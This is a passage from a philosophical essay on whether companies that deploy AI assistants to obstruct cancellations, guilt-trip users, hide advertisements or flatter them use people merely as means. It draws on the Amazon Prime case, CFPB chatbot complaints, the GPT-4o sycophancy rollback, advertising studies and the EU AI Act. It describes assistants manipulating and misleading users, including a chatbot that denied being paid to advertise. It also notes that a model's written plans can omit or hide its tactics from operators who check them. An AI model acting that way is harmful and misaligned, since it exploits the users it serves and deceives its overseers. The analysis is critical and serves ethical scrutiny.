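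Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It told Axios that it had already taken the required steps, in some cases years before (*Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025). The settlement binds only Amazon, and a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's broader "click to cancel" rule in the summer of 2025 (Millar and Marshall, 2025).

Daniel Castro of the technology think tank ITIF (2023) called the complaint "weak tea", because its main evidence was that it took two clicks to join Prime and six to leave. He is right that four extra clicks are a trivial burden for anyone who gets through them. But small losses at each page add up, as repeated requests do. If one customer in ten gave up at each of three pages, 27% would fail to leave and would keep paying $12.99 a month, the price in one version of the terms. The number of people who wanted to leave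 but were still paying afterwards is a better measure than the number of clicks.

### Chatbots that keep people from reaching a human

Customers sometimes need help from a person, and a chatbot can keep them from reaching one. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reviewed complaints about this in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (June 2023). By then, the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and about 37% of Americans had dealt with one in 2022.

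The bureau describes "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a human. One customer with a credit card payment due that day wrote that the virtual assistant kept sending them in circles and that they would now have to pay a late fee. Another was disputing a debt with a company where they had no account, but the chat kept telling them to log in.

These complaints show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Many of the chatbots followed simple rules or looked for keywords, and the bureau blames much of the trouble on their limited abilities. A newer agent might understand both customers and solve their problems without a human. If a chatbot can't do what a customer wants and nobody intended this, the failure isn't obstruction in the sense of a design meant to dissuade people.

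Better technology won't help if the company wants customers stuck in the loop. The bureau says that replacing staff with advanced technology "may also be an intentional choice" by companies that want to increase revenue or reduce write-offs, because automated systems may be less likely to waive fees or negotiate. It doesn't name a bank that did this deliberately. But a capable agent would give such a company more control, because the company could let the agent handle every request except the ones that cost the company money.

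### Using someone who has said no

Ana's case becomes one of pure obstruction if we remove the deception. Suppose the assistant tells her openly that it could cancel her subscription now, but that company policy is to make customers phone first. She would have to miss a meeting worth $50 to her to make the half-hour call this week. Next month she will be on holiday, and the call would cost her only $5 of her time. Another month of boxes would leave her $6 worse off than cancelling today.

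If she calls now, she loses $50. If she waits, she loses $6 on the boxes and $5 on the call, or $11 in all. So she waits, and the company collects another month's fee.

O'Neill's test gives the most direct argument that the company is using Ana merely as a means. She has explicitly refused, and the company is still taking her money. To stop it, she would have to spend half an hour on the telephone. That call is a task the company has set her because she refused, not itself a refusal.

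Refusing always takes some effort, and Ana had to open the chat and type a message. The test therefore has to allow whatever steps the company needs to know that the message comes from her and that she means it. Once she has taken these protective steps, the company knows her answer, and any further step only makes refusing harder. This is also why an extra click matters much less than the call. Hardly anyone will keep paying because of one click, whereas the company requires the call because it stops people from cancelling.

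Kant's view of servants supports the argument. On Kleingeld's reading, an employer may use a servant as a means while their contract is in force, but the servant can revoke consent by ending it. A master might accept that his cook may leave, but require her to have her notice stamped in the next town and keep her working until she finds time to walk there. He would acknowledge her right to leave while continuing to use her without her consent. A reasonable notice period would be different, because it gives the household time to find another cook.

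The company's position is worse by Kleingeld's standard when its assistant obstructs than when it nags. A nagging assistant at least waits for the user to agree, even if she does so only because she is tired. When the assistant obstructs Ana, the company doesn't have her current consent, only an old agreement that she has tried to end. A company that made its use of her conditional on her consent would stop charging her as soon as it knew she had withdrawn it.

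Korsgaard would object that the scheme depends on Ana's powerlessness, because the call would not deter anyone who could end the subscription without the company's help. The scheme is also wrong on Fahmy's account if the company promised at sign-up that Ana could cancel at any time, as Amazon did in its terms for Prime. Kerstein's condition is less clearly met, because the company could reasonably believe that Ana can stop the charges by telephoning. Perhaps she can therefore still consent in his sense, though the call makes this harder.

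### Is the customer only in the way?

A defender of the company might say that it isn't using Ana when it obstructs her. The usher who pushes a spectator aside to save a child treats the spectator as an obstacle rather than a means, and perhaps the company treats Ana's wish to leave the same way.

But the usher would have reached the child sooner if the spectator had stayed at home, whereas the company would have no fee to collect if Ana had never subscribed. Only her decision is in the company's way, and the company is trying to get around it to keep her as a source of income. Because the company needs her participation, it is using her by the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Kerstein.

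It might answer that she doesn't participate, since it needs only the card number on file. This doesn't help much, because the money is hers, and according to Kleingeld, Kant requires actual consent whenever one person wants to use another's powers or property.

The objection works better for some of the chatbots that keep people from reaching a human. The CFPB cites an estimate that banks save about $0.70 each time a chatbot, rather than an employee, deals with a customer. A bank that hides its phone number to save on wages would prefer that the customer had never got in touch. It avoids a cost by obstructing them, but it gains nothing from their presence. The bank may be failing to treat the customer as an end, especially if the problem is urgent, but it is hard to say that it is using them merely as a means. If the bank instead obstructs customers because it profits from their late fees,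 it is using them, even though the chat looks the same.

### The customer accepted the terms

Ana agreed to a subscription that renews until she cancels it. A defender could argue that she has therefore already consented to each monthly payment, and that the company takes only what she promised to pay.

Amazon made a similar argument in court, claiming that customers accept the offer of Prime only once, when they join, and that later payments follow the original terms. If so, the law on recurring charges wouldn't have applied to Prime. The judge rejected this. He reasoned that because members pay month by month and may cancel at any time, each payment works as though the customer had made a separate contract with Amazon for that month and accepted it by staying silent.

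This ruling was about a statute and doesn't settle what Ana has morally consented to, but it shows what is wrong with the defence. A company that renews subscriptions automatically treats silence as a yes. That is reasonable as long as customers can easily speak up, and many of us are glad not to have to renew everything by hand. If the company makes it hard to speak up, it can no longer assume that silent customers want to continue. Ana hasn't even been silent, because she has told the assistant that she wants to leave.

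The defence is better if Ana agreed to the obstacle itself. Kleingeld leaves open whether consent to a general policy implies consent to each of its applications, and presumably it matters how clearly the policy was explained. Suppose the sign-up page had offered a lower price to customers who agreed to cancel only by telephone, and Ana had chosen it. She could hardly complain about having to call. Similarly, someone who takes a cheaper twelve-month contract can't demand to leave after three months.

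Customers rarely get such a choice. The retailer that Mathur and colleagues found, for example, mentioned the telephone only in its terms of service. The CFPB says that people opening a bank account can't tell how hard it will be to reach a human, and find out only once they have a problem. They therefore can't shop around for a bank that answers the telephone.

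## Who uses whom when a model produces the pattern

Someone at the meal-kit company must have decided that customers have to telephone to cancel, but nobody may have decided on the remark about Ana's children. Suppose the company only told its assistant to be warm and to draw on what it remembers about each customer, and the model produced the remark while Ana was trying to cancel. She feels as guilty and the company collects the same fee as if someone had planned the remark, but it is less obvious who has used her.

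This is hardest for Kleingeld's account, because on that account, whether an agent uses someone depends on the agent's own reasoning. If no person reasoned that guilt would keep Ana paying, there may be no maxim to condemn.

Kleingeld discusses a similar case in reply to the philosopher Oliver Sensen, who imagined a mine whose chemical runoff poisons a neighbour's well. She says that we can't tell from the harm alone how to judge the mine's owner. If he deliberately uses the well as a convenient place to dump chemicals, he uses the neighbour merely as a means. If he is negligent, he fails to treat the neighbour as an end but doesn't use her.

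A company whose assistant shames customers by accident differs from the negligent owner, because he has no use for his neighbour, while the company is already using Ana as a source of income. It needs her genuine consent to keep charging her, and on Kleingeld's account the company is responsible for obtaining it. Kleingeld excuses the researcher who was deceived by a subject's twin, because the researcher took care, but she does not excuse the man who ignored a woman's visible discomfort. A company that never checks how its assistant persuades people to stay is more like that man. So if you are already using someone, carelessness about their consent can be enough to make it a case of using them merely as a means.

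### An operator that gives the instruction

The easiest case is an operator that tells the assistant to mention customers' families when they try to cancel. The maxim and most of the benefit are then the operator's, and it uses Ana through the assistant as it might through an employee with a script. The operator is still responsible if the model chose the exact words, just as a manager who tells staff to make departing customers feel guilty is responsible for the remarks they make.

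The developer also earns money if it charges for each message, but it may not know about the instruction and may even forbid such instructions in its terms. The developer is harder to excuse if it learns what the operator is doing and keeps supplying the model.

An experiment on covert advertising shows how much an operator can do with instructions like these. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and told the underlying model to work products into its answers. Their software guessed each person's interests and personality from the conversation and picked a product to suit the topic. The researchers asked the 179 participants, who thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality, to spend about two minutes on each of four tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, then three minutes using the chatbot freely. Some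 participants used a chatbot without advertisements, others used one with unlabelled advertisements, and the rest used one that put a small "Sponsored" link below replies containing advertisements. About half of the people in each condition used GPT-4o and the others used the older GPT-3.5.

Most people whose chatbot advertised to them noticed brand names, but many took these for ordinary suggestions, and some thought the links were references. About half of those shown labelled advertisements didn't notice the label, and only a few clicked on it. With GPT-4o, participants rated answers containing unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any. They also felt more positive about the products than the other groups, and were more likely to say the chatbot had influenced them.

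The evidence about choices is weaker because the researchers relied on what people said and didn't measure purchases. Some of the influence had nothing to do with products. For example, one participant planned to try the chatbot's tips for baking bread. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is more informative because people chose a real book. They were nearly three times as likely to choose a promoted title with a chatbot instructed to persuade them as with a search engine that put promoted titles near the top.

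Someone who asks for a meal plan and gets a concealed advertisement hasn't agreed to serve the advertiser's end. On Kleingeld's account, an operator that hid advertisements this way commercially would therefore be using people merely as means, as would an advertiser that knew how the operator was placing its products. One participant in the experiment by Tang and colleagues asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. The participant complained that this was misleading but technically true. Nobody pays a program, so we have to look at the companies behind a reply to find out whose interests it serves.

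### A developer that trains for engagement

A developer can cause a model to guilt-trip users without asking it to. In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model write replies, scores them and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If replies score well when users keep talking, the model may learn to plead with people who say goodbye. Suppose the developer foresees this and goes ahead.

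The model's pleading raises its score by making users feel guilty, and training strengthens the pleading for that reason. A developer who knows this is relying on people's guilt to reach its target, even if it would have been just as happy for the model to use jokes. The guilt is therefore not just a side effect, as the developer could claim. Hurt feelings would be a side effect if the developer had trained the model to be brief and foreseen that some users would find it curt, because those feelings would do nothing to make the replies shorter.

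Kleingeld judges price gougers in a similar way. They act on a maxim of self-interest and take into account that their buyers have no other way to get water, though they needn't want anyone to be thirsty. The developer likewise acts on a maxim of getting people to stay by whatever means training produces, and takes into account that some of them will stay out of guilt.

Who benefits depends on how the developer sells the model. The maker of a companion app may be both developer and operator and collect all the revenue. If the developer licenses its model to the meal-kit company, it might earn a few cents from Ana's extra messages, while the operator earns a month's fee without knowing why fewer customers are leaving. The developer would then be using Ana merely as a means for very little money, while the operator might have done nothing worse than fail to test the model. The developer also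 can't claim that every model ends up like this, since DarkBench found large differences between companies' models.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

A model can also pick up a pattern that its developer doesn't foresee. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

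Nobody had set out to make the model flatter users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

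Before the update launched, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-launch test for it. It released the update based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's maxim seems to have been something like "release an update if users like it and our tests find no serious problem". That isn't a maxim of flattering people to keep them as customers, although OpenAI would have benefited if they had come back more often. OpenAI also withdrew the update even though users had liked it in trials. This looks more like failing to treat users as ends than using them merely as means. But it is a close call, because the company's own experts had warned it and users had presumably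 not agreed to get flattery instead of advice.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their replies to exploit quirks in the people who evaluate them. If such a quirk is a cognitive bias, the update exploited a bias though no one decided to exploit it. The bias-only view states only a necessary condition, so it doesn't settle whether this counts as using anyone.

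### Are good ratings a kind of consent?

A defender of the update could say that users got what they voted for. The best evidence on what users like is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). Across 11 models, the AI affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. In posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases where the community had not.

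The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. People who talked to a sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again.

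The comparison exaggerates people's taste for flattery because the other chatbot wasn't neutral. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many of us would prefer a flatterer to that, but might still like a fair-minded adviser best. The disapproval may also account for some of the differences in how people judged their own conduct. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and say people often took neutral replies as approval.

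Even a strong preference for the flattering chatbot wouldn't amount to consent to flattery. Participants often described it as objective, fair or honest. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to flattery, thinking it is an honest opinion, has agreed to receive honest opinions and doesn't know what they are rating. The ratings then train the next version, which may flatter other people who never rated anything.

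### A model that plans the remark

Many agents write out a plan before they act. Ana's assistant might write that she has children, that mentioning them could make her feel guilty, and that she may then decide to stay. This reads like practical reasoning, with her staying as the end and her guilt as the means. Unlike the flattery in the ChatGPT update, this tactic has a stated purpose, which anyone with access to the plan can read.

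The plan expresses a maxim only if the model can act on principles and set its own ends, the capacity Kant calls humanity. If it can, the model uses Ana on the company's behalf, much as an overzealous employee might. We would then have to ask whether the company was using the model merely as a means, since nobody asked for the model's consent. If the model lacks that capacity, the plan is just text that helps produce more text and expresses no maxim.

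We can judge the company without settling whether the model has ends of its own, because the company gets the fee either way and the model can't pay Ana back. A shop that pays its staff a bonus for every customer they talk out of leaving should expect some of them to use guilt, even if it never suggests this. A company that tells an agent to minimise cancellations should expect the same. If the company also stores the agent's plans and never reads them, it can hardly claim it had no way of knowing.

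The developer trained the model and the operator deployed it, so each could blame the other. It seems fairest to ask what each could have found out and changed. The operator knows what instructions it gave and can read the conversations in which customers tried to cancel. The developer controls the training and can test how the model responds to ordinary sales instructions. Ana has dealt only with the operator, which also charges her, so she can reasonably expect it to put things right, whoever caused the problem.

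### Manipulation without a manipulator

On some accounts of manipulation, the remark wouldn't count as manipulative if nobody intended it. Noggle's influencer-centred account, for example, applies only to someone who has intentions and ideals for other people. Its defenders could therefore deny that a model manipulates anyone, or look for the intention in the people who instructed the model.

Crediting models with intentions might not help. Werner imagines a man, Egon, who believes that other people's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal when they serve his interests. He deceives and coerces people, but on the influencer-centred account he can never manipulate them, because he always moves them towards what he considers ideal. A model trained only to retain customers might be in the same position. If it has an ideal for Ana at all, it is that she stays, and making her feel guilty brings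 her closer to it.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts from the victim instead. On his view, behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello comes to believe that his wife is unfaithful because Iago tricks him, and this belief would be just as manipulated if Iago were a robot. An injustice can also persist without anyone still causing it. Before there was a term for sexual harassment, women found it hard to make sense of their experience, and this could affect what they did. So technology could leave people manipulated even if it has no intentions. Klenk once argued that such technology is itself *manipulative*, because it can't care about our reasons, but he is no longer sure and leaves the question open.

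Klenk's account seems too broad. A mugging is an injustice that explains why the victim hands over her wallet, but the mugger forces her rather than manipulates her. Klenk also discusses road underpasses so low that they keep some residents from reaching a public beach. He says that the city's architecture manipulates these residents, but it would be more natural to say that it shuts them out. We also can't use the account to determine whether the company has wronged Ana, because we need to know that she has suffered an injustice before we can say that she was manipulated.

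Whether Ana's consent was valid is a separate question from whether the company used her merely as a means. Her consent may be defective because she stayed out of undeserved guilt, regardless of where the remark came from. If the company took reasonable care and couldn't have been expected to know about the remark because it was a fluke, it hasn't used her merely as a means. But it has still collected a fee that she never properly agreed to pay, and it should return the money.

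### Learning of the effect and keeping it

Klenk acknowledges that if people can be manipulated without a manipulator, there is a gap in responsibility, and suggests that we focus on the duty to prevent manipulation. In practice the gap may not last long, because companies measure what their assistants achieve. If a company learns that its assistant keeps customers by making them feel guilty, and leaves it running because this is profitable, the company has adopted the tactic. The tactic may have begun by accident, but the company now has a reason for keeping it, which it can state as a maxim. The same is true of the mine owner if he discovers that the runoff is reaching the well and carries on because the well is a cheap place to put it.

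A company can adopt a tactic without knowing what it is. Suppose the meal-kit company tests two versions of its assistant and finds that one keeps 4% more of the customers who want to cancel. It switches everyone to that version without anyone reading the conversations, in which the assistant keeps bringing up people's children. Nobody at the company has a maxim about guilt, but they do have the maxim of using whichever version keeps the most customers. Under that maxim, a customer who stays out of guilt counts the same as one who stays for a good discount. They haven't made their use of customers conditional on genuine consent, so they fail Kleingeld's test.

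This reply has limits, because a company that discovers a problem needs time to fix it. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night after the release and took about another day to restore the old version safely. It would be unfair to say that the company had adopted the flattery in the meantime. An operator with a million customers may also know that its assistant will occasionally make a shaming remark, however carefully the operator tests it. Keeping the assistant in service doesn't use those customers merely as means if the operator is trying to make such remarks rarer and lets anyone who stayed because of one cancel with a refund.

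### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act deals with unplanned manipulation differently. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

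The word "effect" extends the ban to companies that never aimed to distort anyone's behaviour, and the Act's preamble adds that they need not have intended the harm. A principle that judges maxims would excuse such a company if it had taken proper care. Covering such companies makes sense if the law is mainly meant to protect people, since a regulator can more easily measure how an assistant changes customers' decisions than establish what the managers were thinking. But a company could still argue that a remark nobody planned isn't a "purposefully" manipulative technique, so the ban may cover fewer accidents than the word "effect" suggests.

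In other ways the ban is narrower than Kant's rule. Losing one month's meal-kit fee is unlikely to count as significant harm, even if the company deliberately lied to get it. Kant's rule has no harm threshold, and on Kleingeld's account the maxim behind a failed trick also violates it. A company could therefore comply with the Act and still use thousands of people merely as means by tricking each of them out of a small sum.

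### Would it still work if the user knew?

An operator can inspect an agent's written plan, though not the model's maxims, and could begin by asking whether each step would still work if the user knew its purpose. Korsgaard's reading supports this check most directly, because she condemns actions that depend on the other person's ignorance to work. Kleingeld's requirement that people know what end they are serving also supports it.

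The false deadline fails the check, since Ana would ignore it if she knew why the assistant had mentioned it. Covert advertising also does badly. Participants in the experiment by Tang and colleagues trusted the chatbot less when it labelled its advertisements, and some felt angry or tricked when they found out. Flattery may fail too. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues conjecture that people might stop preferring a sycophantic chatbot once they could see what it was doing, as they would stop trusting a friend whose praise turned out to be insincere. In one of their experiments, people who believed that the advice came from an AI were swayed as much as those who believed a human had written it, but knowing that an AI wrote the advice would not have told them its purpose.

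The check is difficult to carry out because telling people something doesn't guarantee that they take it in. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows this:

| How the system promoted books | Share choosing a promoted book | Average accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
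| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion worked nearly as well with the warning and labels as without them, so it would seem to pass the check. But even people who had the labels in front of them were poor at identifying which books the chatbot had favoured, though the accuracy figures count people who noticed no bias as zero. Many of them apparently didn't connect the labels with the advice they were getting.

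The check also passes tactics that work in the open. Ana can know why the assistant mentions her children, asks her again or sends her to the telephone, and still end up paying. The check also rejects some harmless steps. A bank's assistant might ask a caller to confirm a false address to catch impostors, which works only if the impostor doesn't realise the question is a test. Korsgaard could allow this under her special principles for dealing with people who are deceiving us, but someone has to read the plan and recognise the exception.

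### Does a refusal end it?

The operator can also check what the agent plans to do if the user says no. The agent passes if it plans to cancel and fails if it plans to make another offer, change the subject or mention the children, unless it has something new and relevant to tell the user. O'Neill's test of whether people could stop the use by refusing supports this check, and so does Kleingeld's view of how people must respond to a refusal.

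This check catches nagging and obstruction, which the other check misses. In the advertising experiment, many participants told the chatbot to stop promoting products. Tang and colleagues report that GPT-4o tended to put the user's request first, while GPT-3.5 had trouble removing the advertisements. One participant repeatedly asked the chatbot to leave product links out of a cover letter, but the final version still included a website.

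But people can refuse only what they notice. Ana won't object to a false deadline that she believes, so an agent could lie to her, promise to respect her answer and still pass the test. An agent should also sometimes persist after a refusal. If a patient tells a pharmacy's assistant to stop talking about side effects and then orders two drugs that are dangerous together, the assistant should mention the danger anyway.

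Passing doesn't show that the agent or its operator respects consent on principle, as Kleingeld's account requires. An agent might stop at the first refusal only because arguing rarely works. An operator could check this by rewarding persistence more in a test and seeing whether the agent's plan changes. If the agent then starts to ignore refusals, it accepted them earlier only because that was convenient. Even an agent that always stops might be following a rule that its operator introduced to avoid a fine.

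Neither check works if the tactic isn't in the plan. A model can make a remark meant to induce guilt without planning it, and its written reasoning can leave out whatever shaped the reply. Training a model until its plans pass both checks might just make the plans look more innocent. So the operator also has to read some of the conversations, especially those in which a customer said no and is still paying.
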